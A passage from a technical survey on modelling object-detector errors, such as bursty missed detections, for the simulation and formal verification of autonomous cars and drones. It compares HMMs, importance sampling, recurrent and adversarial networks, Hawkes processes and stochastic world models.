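The collision counts agree well, although counts of this size are compatible with the imitation causing anywhere from 25% fewer collisions than the real detector to 50% more. The times between collisions agree less well. One possible cause is that the imitation draws each detection from the object's position, occlusion and type, with no memory of the previous frame. The real detector's errors persist, which could bunch its collisions together. Another possible cause is that the real detector mistakes street furniture for obstacles, while the imitation produces no false alarms. These false alarms disrupt the planner and explain the low completion rate. The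 study can't separate the two causes because none of its baselines was an imitation with memory.

### A drone simulator with and without memory

In *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*, Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023) built a Markov model of missed detections that persist from frame to frame. They used it in a drone-control simulator and found that it estimated control performance better than a model with independent errors.

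They attribute the effect to a lower sample rate for the control commands. For example, the braking detector runs at ten frames per second and delivers nine detections per second on average. If misses are independent, the controller receives detections at close to that rate all the time. If misses come in bursts, it receives 9.8 per second in clear conditions and 1.8 per second during an outage, which lasts about a second. A controller tuned for nine updates per second may perform badly at 1.8.

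The result supports using an error model with memory over one without, but only in one simulator and for one kind of vehicle. It doesn't settle which kind of memory a model needs, and a simulator can't show that real flights follow the same pattern. Later work has mostly assumed that misses follow a Markov model. Yan and colleagues, for example, build Markov misses into a driving model to design a controller, but they don't repeat the drone comparison on another system.

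### How many runs a test needs

The burst model predicts 12.8 failures of the braking car in 500 runs, and the independent model predicts 0.005. The chance of seeing no failures is about two in a million under the burst model, and the chance of seeing at least one is 0.5% under the independent model. So 500 runs are plenty to distinguish the two models.

Other questions need far more. If N runs include no failure, the failure probability is below 3/N with 95% confidence.

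| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Tell 0.0256 from 0.00001 | 500 |
| Tell 0.0256 from 0.0146, the value with one frame of memory | about 1,100 |
| Show that the failure probability is below 0.00001, if no run fails | 300,000 |
| The same, if one run fails | 474,000 |
| Measure a probability of 0.00001 to within 10% | 10 million |

The second row is based on an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The last row uses the approximate relative standard error of a plain simulation estimate, √(1/(N·μ)), where μ is the failure probability.

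On an ordinary laptop processor, Sadeghi and colleagues needed 1.64 seconds per frame with their first detector, including the simulated lidar, and 0.087 seconds with the model that imitates it. Simulating 300,000 runs of 100 frames would therefore take about a year and a half with the detector and a month with the imitation. Graphics processors would make the detector much faster, but directly testing a very low failure probability still takes a lot of computing time, and the test must be repeated after each change to the controller.

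### Sampling rare failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating with an altered error model that makes failures more common, then correcting for the change. Each run's weight is its probability under the real error model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the real model misses in 2% of frames and the altered model in 50%, every miss multiplies the weight by 0.04 and every hit by 1.96. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

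In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) tested an emergency-braking system in simulation using a learned model of its detector's errors. They trained the image detector YOLOv3 on KITTI, then fitted a small neural network that predicts from 14 variables, such as distance, occlusion and vehicle type, whether YOLOv3 will detect a given object. In the CARLA simulation, where only the detections are random, the car under test follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind it. The leading car stops abruptly, and a gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash.

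A good sampler is hard to find when no ordinary run crashes. The method uses ten rounds of 100 runs. After each round, it ranks the runs by how close they came to a crash and refits the sampler to make runs like the worst few per cent more likely. The sampler sets the detection probability from the distance between the cars. After the last round, it left this probability unchanged at safe distances and gradually lowered it at distances where failing to brake would cause a crash.

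| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection probability fixed at 50% | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection probability fixed at 50%, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned sampler | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed sampler's runs crash often, but in ways that are extremely improbable under the real error model. Its small standard error can also mislead. The standard error of its first estimate was only 18% of the estimate, but if the learned sampler is right, that estimate was too low by some 33 orders of magnitude. The learned sampler's standard error was 76%. No exact answer exists for comparison, so Innes and Ramamoorthy judged the samplers by how many runs crashed and how probable those crashes were.

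A model checker gives the exact answer for a chain as small as the braking car's, so importance sampling is unnecessary. Importance sampling becomes useful when the plant is a black-box simulator, but even then a small chain with a known answer is a good test of the sampler.

The 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ figure assumes that detections are independent given the 14 variables. Sampling from the model cannot test this assumption. To motivate their method, Innes and Ramamoorthy put the probability that a 99% accurate detector misses 20 frames in a row at 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. But if 1% of frames fall in outages that last 11 frames on average (about half a second at their frame rate), and the detector misses 82% of frames during an outage and very few outside, its accuracy is still 99%, while the probability of 20 consecutive misses is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

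They acknowledge that their method assumes the fitted error model is well calibrated, and that time of day, weather and road reflections also affect detection. On held-out obstacles, the network scored 0.226 on the forecast measure used above, compared with 0.260 for a constant detection rate. The 14 variables therefore account for only about 13% of the uncertainty. The rest might come from chance or from causes that last for seconds, and a score computed separately for each obstacle can't distinguish the two.

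With a latent condition, the sampler can alter the starting and transition probabilities as well as the miss rates, and the weights then also include the ratios of the original to the altered probabilities. For the braking car, if the sampler starts 90% of the runs in an outage instead of 10%, those runs get a weight of 1/9 and the others get 9. With 500 runs, this reduces the relative standard error from 28% to 9%, which would otherwise take about 4,500 runs.

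### Simulated and real images

A detector may fail in different places and for different lengths of time on rendered images than on the road. Piazzoni and colleagues cite evidence that perception networks transfer poorly between synthetic and real data. The closed-loop comparison in a simulator therefore tests whether two latent conditions and a given grid are enough to predict failures for a detector of this kind. It doesn't test whether the values of p, r and the miss rates are right for the real camera. The CARLA tests by Cleaveland and colleagues have the same limit.

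Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that a simulator doesn't need realistic images, as long as the simulated perception is accurate in the same situations as the real one. The errors then come from the real log, and the simulator provides only the physics. When errors come in bursts, the situation must include what happened in the previous frames, so validation depends mostly on the tests on held-out sequences.

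The remaining test uses the physical car. Five hundred approaches to a foam dummy on a test track are feasible and could expose a failure probability of a few per cent. They would have to include low sun, rain and parked vans in known proportions. Track tests cannot feasibly demonstrate a failure probability of 0.00001, so the evidence for it has to come from the held-out sequences, the plant model and the model checker's calculation.

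### When independence is enough

An independent error model is good enough when the latent condition changes much faster than the controller and the plant respond. The plant then averages over many short outages, and only the overall miss rate matters. The scalar control loop from the discussion of stability shows the difference. The original loop is the fast one in the table below. In a slow version, a measurement reduces the deviation by only 2% and a dropout lets it grow by 0.5%. Both loops lose 10% of measurements, either independently or in total outages of 11.1 frames on average. The table gives the long-run factor per frame for the mean squared deviation:

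| Loop | Independent losses | Losses in outages |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.335 | 1.004 |
| Slow | 0.965 | 0.968 |

The slow loop needs 34 frames of measurements to halve a deviation, about three times the length of a typical outage, and the independent model is already accurate.

A system that fails after an unbroken streak is much less forgiving. The next table keeps the braking detector's miss rates and its 10% share of bad frames, and changes only how long outages last:

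| Mean outage, in frames | Probability of five misses |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (independent) | 0.00001 |
| 1.2 | 0.00007 |
| 2.2 | 0.0036 |
| 11.1 | 0.0256 |

Outages lasting just over two frames raise the risk more than 300-fold. For this car, "much faster" means that the condition lasts barely longer than one frame. Motro and Ghosh's tracking example was similarly sensitive, since a half-life of one frame was enough to change a lost car from probably absent to probably present.

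Misses can also be independent under a slowly changing condition if the plant state or a measured input already accounts for that condition. In CARLA, Sadeghi and colleagues' imitation of the perception system received each object's degree of occlusion in every frame, which may be why it did so well without memory. If misses in a real log are no longer correlated once the frames are grouped by distance, occlusion and lighting, an error table indexed by those inputs is enough. Assuming independence is also safe where bursts make failure less likely, as in a system that fails after a single miss, provided the result is reported as an upper bound on the failure probability.

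When it is unclear whether the model needs the latent condition, the simplest test is to run the model checker twice, once with the fitted p and r and once with values that make misses independent at the same average rate, as with the PRISM listing. If the two failure probabilities agree to within the accuracy required for the safety case, the latent condition can be removed.

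## Neural sequence models of detector errors compared with hidden Markov models

A log of detector errors may contain more structure than two or three hidden states can represent. Glare can build up gradually, and a detector may detect an object intermittently before losing it. Each pattern needs extra states in a hidden Markov model. A neural sequence model keeps its memory in a vector of numbers and learns from the log how to update it. It can fit detector errors closely, but its memory is hard to encode in a model checker.

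### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one frame at a time. In frame t it receives an input vector x_t, for example the distance, the degree of occlusion and whether the previous frame was a miss. It combines this input with its memory h from the previous frame:

```
h_t            = φ(W·x_t + H·h_(t−1) + b)
P(miss in t)   = σ(v·h_t + a)
```

W, H, b, v and a are fitted weights, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To generate an error sequence, a program draws a hit or a miss with the computed probability, puts the result into the next frame's input, and repeats. Training uses the real results from the log and minimises the sum of −log(probability of the actual result). This is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, as Baum–Welch does for an HMM, but it uses gradient descent.

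Plain recurrent networks learn long dependencies badly because the training signal fades as it passes back through many frames. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks add a memory cell c with the update

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·(new content),

where the network computes the gates f and i afresh in each frame, usually between 0 and 1. With f at 0.9, a stored value decays at the same rate as the correlation between misses in the braking example. With f at 1 and a constant input, the cell counts frames, like the age counter for outages.

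A network's memory differs from a latent condition, which is random and unobserved. The memory follows from the inputs and past results, so anyone with the log can compute it. Its counterpart in the HMM is the probability π that the next frame is bad, given the results so far. For the braking detector, a miss changes π to

0.01 + 0.9 × 0.82π / (0.02 + 0.80π),

and a similar formula applies after a hit. Starting from 0.1, one miss raises π to 0.748, which gives the same 0.618 for another miss as the matrix calculation. One memory number with the right update rule therefore reproduces this detector's forecasts exactly, and a larger memory helps only if the real detector has more structure.

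In an early driving example, *Towards Modeling of Perception Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Mitra, Choudhury and colleagues trained recurrent networks on KITTI to model the errors in a camera system's two-dimensional boxes. In the slides *Perception error modelling for autonomous driving* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues describe the modelled quantity as the offset between the true and detected boxes. An offset exists only when the detector outputs a box, so this quantity can't represent a miss. Piazzoni and colleagues also warn that numerical comparisons between published sensor-error models are meaningless because the models describe such different things.

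### Adversarial training on the Volvo data

One direct comparison exists because two studies used the same private data. *Recurrent Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks for Autonomous Driving Sensor Modelling* (Arnelid, Listo Zec and Mohammadiha, 2019) modelled the same position errors of the Volvo radar and camera system that Listo Zec and colleagues had earlier modelled with their input-driven HMM.

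A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an artificial sample, and the discriminator D computes the probability that a given sample is real. In the conditional version, both also receive the measured inputs y. Training looks for

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x | y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | y) | y))],

where x is a real error sequence. If the artificial sequences had exactly the real distribution, the best discriminator would return 0.5 every time.

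Arnelid and colleagues built both the generator and the discriminator from LSTM cells. In each frame, the generator passes fresh noise to one recurrent network and the inputs to another. A final layer combines their outputs with the current inputs and returns the position error. The discriminator processes a whole sequence and returns a probability for each frame. Keeping the noise in its own network gave finer control over the amount of randomness, and connecting the current inputs directly to the final layer made training faster and more stable.

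The series come from four days of driving and average 197 frames in length. The table uses the same measures as the HMM study, and lower is better in every column:

| Model | Distance for errors | Distance for first differences | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-driven autoregressive HMM | 0.130 | 0.150 | 0.670 |
| Earlier recurrent adversarial network | 0.337 | 0.527 | 0.448 |
| Generator alone, trained on absolute error | 0.342 | 0.550 | 0.392 |
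| Network of Arnelid and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.503 |

The generator trained on absolute error has the best RMSE but reproduces the error distributions worst, which confirms that RMSE is a poor measure for a random model. The adversarial network scores better than the input-driven HMM on every measure. But the HMM study's other autoregressive model, which has fixed transitions, matches the network's score of 0.11 for first differences, the measure most closely related to timing. The network's clear gain over that model is in the overall distribution of errors.

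That gain is weak evidence that the network reproduces rare errors. A model that never produced the largest 1% of errors but was otherwise perfect would have a distance of 0.071, better than the 0.082 in the table. The training objective is also insensitive to rare errors. If 1% of real tracks contain a long outage and the generator never produces one, the best discriminator moves the objective by only 0.007, from −1.386 to −1.379. Under maximum likelihood, a model that gives a real sequence probability zero has a log-likelihood of minus infinity. The adversarial network can't be scored by likelihood, because it produces samples without their probabilities.

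All the trained networks also began every series with a similar false transient, which faded once the LSTM memory had processed enough frames. The memory started at zero. Arnelid and colleagues tried random starting values, but these slowed training greatly and made it less stable. *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2020), which adapts the method to vehicle paths, also starts the generator's memory at zero. The transient does limited harm in a series of 197 frames, but it could cover the whole event when a pedestrian steps out five frames before it is too late to brake. An HMM avoids this problem with its explicit starting probabilities π.

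More recent work has focused more on errors across a whole scene than on errors over time. *EMPERROR*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, uses a transformer, a network that relates all the objects in a scene to one another. It draws a random vector for each possible detection and decodes the vectors together into a list of detections, including false alarms and duplicates. Training minimises the difference between its boxes and the real detector's, plus a penalty that keeps the random vectors close to what the scene alone predicts. Searching over these vectors for plausible errors that make a planner crash raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%.

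The model receives the true scene and the map at one moment, but not the errors from the previous frame. If a simulation drew new vectors in each frame, its errors would therefore be independent across frames given the scene. The search also returns bad cases without estimating a failure probability.

### Misses triggered by earlier errors

A Hawkes process lies between a constant error rate and a network. It is a random sequence of events in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, used one to model how bad images from a camera cause missed detections in the next stage of the software. The rate of misses at time t is

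λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ M·ω·exp(−ω·(t − t_i)), summed over the bad images at times t_i before t.

Here λ₀ is the miss rate without bad images, M is the average number of extra misses per bad image, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The fit first estimates λ₀ from runs without injected faults. The paper gives this estimate as the average of the event times, but the standard estimate is the number of events divided by the observation time. The fit then estimates M and ω with an algorithm that, like Baum–Welch, uses fractional counts. If λ₀ = 3, M = 1 and ω = 2, and a miss occurs 0.1 time units after the only bad image, the bad image contributes 2·exp(−0.2) = 1.64 to a total rate of 4.64. The algorithm therefore attributes 35% of the miss to the bad image.

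These were the true values in a numerical test with 50 simulated data sets. The average estimates were 2.99, 0.98 and 1.91, and the estimate of ω was the least certain, with a standard deviation of 0.30. In the test, a bad image arrived every 0.05 time units for five units, which raised the rate of misses from 3 to about 23. If each frame also lasts 0.05 units, the probability of at least one miss in a frame rises from 0.14 to 0.68.

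The team then injected faults into CARLA connected to Autoware, an open-source driving system. They fitted the model to the first nine time units and predicted the number of misses in the tenth. Compared with a constant rate, the Hawkes process reduced the average prediction error by 15% for distorted images, 54% for noisy ones and 34% for damaged ones. This is a fairly easy test because the faults cause extra misses by design. Pan and colleagues didn't include an HMM, which would have been harder to beat than a constant rate.

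In this model, misses are independent given the times of the bad images, so they cluster only because the bad images do. The model therefore resembles one whose miss rate depends on current and past inputs, with older inputs counting less. It needs a record of when the images were bad, which fault injection provides but a road log usually doesn't.

The exponential decay is convenient for model checking because one number R, the current extra rate, summarises all past bad images. R shrinks by the factor exp(−ω·Δ) over a frame of length Δ and jumps by M·ω at each bad image. It is continuous, but a verifier can round it up to the next value on a grid in every frame. If additional misses never help the system, this gives an upper bound on the failure probability, except that the grid needs a highest value, and capping R there can break the bound.

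### Why a network's memory resists model checking

A neural network's memory has no safe direction for rounding, because a higher value in one entry may raise the miss probability now and lower it three frames later. Rounding also leaves too many possible memories. If each entry of a 64-number memory is rounded to only two levels, there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible memories, and the product model multiplies that number by the number of plant states. Without rounding, almost every history of hits and misses leads to a different memory. An adversarial generator adds fresh noise in each frame, so even one history can lead to infinitely many memories.

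For a very short horizon, a network with explicit probabilities still gives an exact failure probability. The braking car that needs one detection fails only if all five frames are misses, so its failure probability is the product of five network outputs along that history. The car that needs two consecutive detections in ten frames fails in 144 of the 1,024 possible histories, and a program can evaluate them all. Over a minute at ten frames per second, about 10¹²⁵ histories contain no two consecutive detections, which is too many to evaluate individually.

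The remaining option is to simulate many runs and count the failures, which gives an estimate that varies between experiments. For the two-detection car with the burst model, a model checker returns 0.0396 every time. In 10,000 simulated runs, one would expect about 396 failures and a 95% confidence interval from 0.036 to 0.043. If the experiment were repeated, about one in twenty such intervals would not contain the true value. If the requirement is a failure probability below 0.04, 10,000 runs are too few to determine whether the car meets it. Narrowing the interval to 0.0004 either side of the estimate takes about 900,000 runs.

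Simulation also needs a rule for every choice the model leaves open. A model checker computes the maximum over all schedulers, whereas random choices in a simulator give an average over some of them. A simulated run must end, so properties without a time limit need an additional argument.

Rare failures are where the cost becomes serious. A standard bound that holds for any failure probability requires

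N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs for an absolute error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. To measure a probability of 0.00001 to within 10%, ε must be 0.000001, and the bound asks for 1.8 trillion. The earlier formula for rare failures needs far fewer, about 38 million at the same confidence. With 100 frames per run, that is still 3.8 billion evaluations of the network.

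Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed. With a recurrent network, each run's weight can be computed directly from the network's miss probabilities. With an adversarial generator, one can instead draw the noise from a different distribution and weight each run by the ratio of the original noise density to the new one. Neither method corrects a model that can't produce long outages.

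### Stochastic world models

Another way to verify a network is to compute bounds on its outputs for a whole set of inputs at once. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a complete loop of camera, controller and vehicle. Their world model replaces only the camera, whereas an error model replaces both the camera and the detector. It generates an image from the vehicle's state, and the actual perception network processes that image.

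The world model is a function g(s, z) of the state s and a few latents z, which are physical quantities such as the height of the sun. One layer turns the state into a coarse grid of features, and three further stages enlarge this grid to an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The latents enter near the end, where they rescale and shift each channel:

new channel = (1 + γ(z)) · channel + β(z).

The state fixes the geometry, and the latents change the appearance. The model has no other random input. A range of z corresponds to a range of sun heights, whereas an adversarial generator's noise has no direct physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which weather a proof over a range of noise values covers. The team also chose operations that existing verifiers can bound tightly.

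In the main test, a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance to the obstacle from the image, and a learned controller uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times per second. To train the world model, the team rendered 13,056 colour frames from 240 runs in CARLA. They sampled the sun's height between 0 and 90 degrees once per run and split the data by run. The model has 28,591 parameters and took about 30 seconds to train.

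On held-out frames, the world model scored 0.823 on structural similarity, a measure of image agreement with a maximum of 1. An existing adversarial generator with 3.86 million parameters scored 0.489, but the comparison is uneven because the generator was trained on unpublished data. The margin was smaller for a taxiing aircraft, where world models of three sizes scored 0.867 to 0.904 and the best generator scored 0.855.

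#### What the verifier computes

The verifier divides the starting states, up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. It first simulates 5,000 samples from each cell and marks a cell as unsafe if any sample leads to a confirmed collision. For each remaining cell, it computes bounds on every pixel value across all states in the cell and all sun heights. From these it bounds the distance estimate, then the braking command, then the next state, and repeats this at each time step. The cell is safe if the bounds guarantee that the car stops before the distance reaches zero.

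The bounds loosen as they accumulate, so the verifier splits undecided cells into smaller ones and tries tighter methods. The most effective method works backwards from a collision to show that no state in the computed set can still reach it.

| Camera model | Verifier | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial generator, greyscale | earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
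| Adversarial generator, greyscale | new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In the last row, the verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in all. The colour result uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark because the original network takes much more computation to verify. The simpler network has a mean distance error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original.

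Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe even with perfect perception. With the paper's constants, a car that brakes fully from the first step still hits the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states. So only a few per cent of the cells can be unsafe because of the camera, the perception network or the controller.

#### Whether the sun may jump

During training, the sun's height stayed fixed within each run. In the verified system, z may take any value in its range at every step, regardless of its previous value. If a simulator drew z at random at each step, its errors would be independent given the plant state, and any burst caused by a low sun would disappear.

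The proof doesn't have this flaw because it doesn't sample sun heights. It covers every sequence of them, including one in which the sun stays at its worst height throughout. But it also covers sequences in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. These impossible jumps may leave a safe cell undecided, and a collision that requires them would be a false alarm. One remedy would be to treat the sun's height as a third state variable that never changes, though this would require more cells.

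The guarantee also contains no probabilities. It suits a perception network that always returns a distance with a modest error, but the braking detector misses 10% of frames. A proof that allows a miss in any frame must allow five in a row, so every approach would count as unsafe. The guarantee covers a smear on the lens or a parked van only if a latent represents it. The team also notes that all the frames are simulated, that no formal result connects the world model to a real camera, and that the bounding software is not proven safe against rounding errors.

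### Fitting a finite model to a network's samples

A network and a model checker can still work together if a finite HMM stands between them. The method has four steps:

1. Simulate the closed loop with the network as its error model, and record the sequences of hits and misses with their inputs.
2. Fit HMMs with one, two, three and more latent conditions to these sequences.
3. On fresh samples, measure how much worse each HMM forecasts than the network does.
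4. Put the smallest adequate HMM into the product model and run the model checker.

For the third step, let D be the average over sampled runs of log(probability under the network) − log(probability under the HMM). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and it limits how far their failure probabilities can differ. If the failure probability is P under the network and Q under the HMM, then

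P·log(P/Q) + (1 − P)·log((1 − P)/(1 − Q)) ≤ D.

If the model checker gives a failure probability Q = 0.0256 and D is 0.001 for a five-frame run, the network's own failure probability P lies between 0.019 and 0.033. If Q is 0.00001, the same D allows P to be almost 40 times Q. A small average loss therefore supports the reduced model for common failures but not for rare ones.

The formula needs explicit probabilities, which an adversarial network does not provide, so engineers can only compare statistics of its samples, such as run lengths and correlations, as they would with held-out drives. Suppose a network had learned the earlier mixture of short and long outages. A two-condition HMM with the same mean outage would produce too few long runs of misses and too little correlation between distant frames. Adding a third condition would remove both differences.

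Sampling from a network takes little compute, and a large sample can make the result look more certain than it is. A million sampled frames contain about 9,000 outages and determine the network's r to within about 1%. But if the network learned from a log with 180 outages, the real detector's r is still uncertain by at least 7%. The intervals for an IMDP must therefore come from resampling the original drives, retraining the network on each resample and refitting the HMM.

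More flexible networks don't always forecast better. Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried a complex Bayesian neural network on their KITTI detections, but their original, simpler network did best in cross-validation. The natural first check is to compare the likelihood of held-out drives under a neural model and under an HMM fitted directly to the log. If the neural model isn't clearly better, it adds nothing to verification.

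A world model allows a different reduction, which divides the sun's height into a few ranges and treats each range as a latent condition. Running the perception network on images generated for each range and distance cell fills the table α_i(s, y), and weather records or maps supply the transition probabilities. The model checker can then account for how often a low sun occurs and how long it lasts.

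| Model | Fidelity | Data needs | Kind of guarantee | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM with a few latent conditions | Captures persistence, but needs extra states for unusual outage lengths | Enough outages; 180 give r to within about 7% | Exact probability for the model, including the maximum over schedulers | Hundreds of states for one object; grows quickly with more |
| Hawkes process | Better than a constant rate; no test against an HMM | Times of upstream errors, for example from fault injection | Statistical, or an upper bound after rounding | One memory number per upstream stage |
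| Recurrent network | Can represent complex patterns over time | Many tracks, split by drive | Exact over a few frames, otherwise statistical | Long runs, but rare failures are expensive |
| Recurrent adversarial network | Best error distribution on the Volvo data; rare errors unverified | Over 12,000 series in the Volvo study | Statistical only | Same as for a recurrent network |
| Stochastic world model | Good image similarity in simulation; no test on a real camera | 13,056 simulated frames | Safety for every latent value, without probabilities | Two state variables and 32 × 32 pixels; 550 GPU-hours for 82% of cells |
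| HMM fitted to a network's samples | Loses whatever the chosen number of conditions can't represent | The network's original log | Exact for the HMM, with a measured gap to the network | Same as for an HMM |
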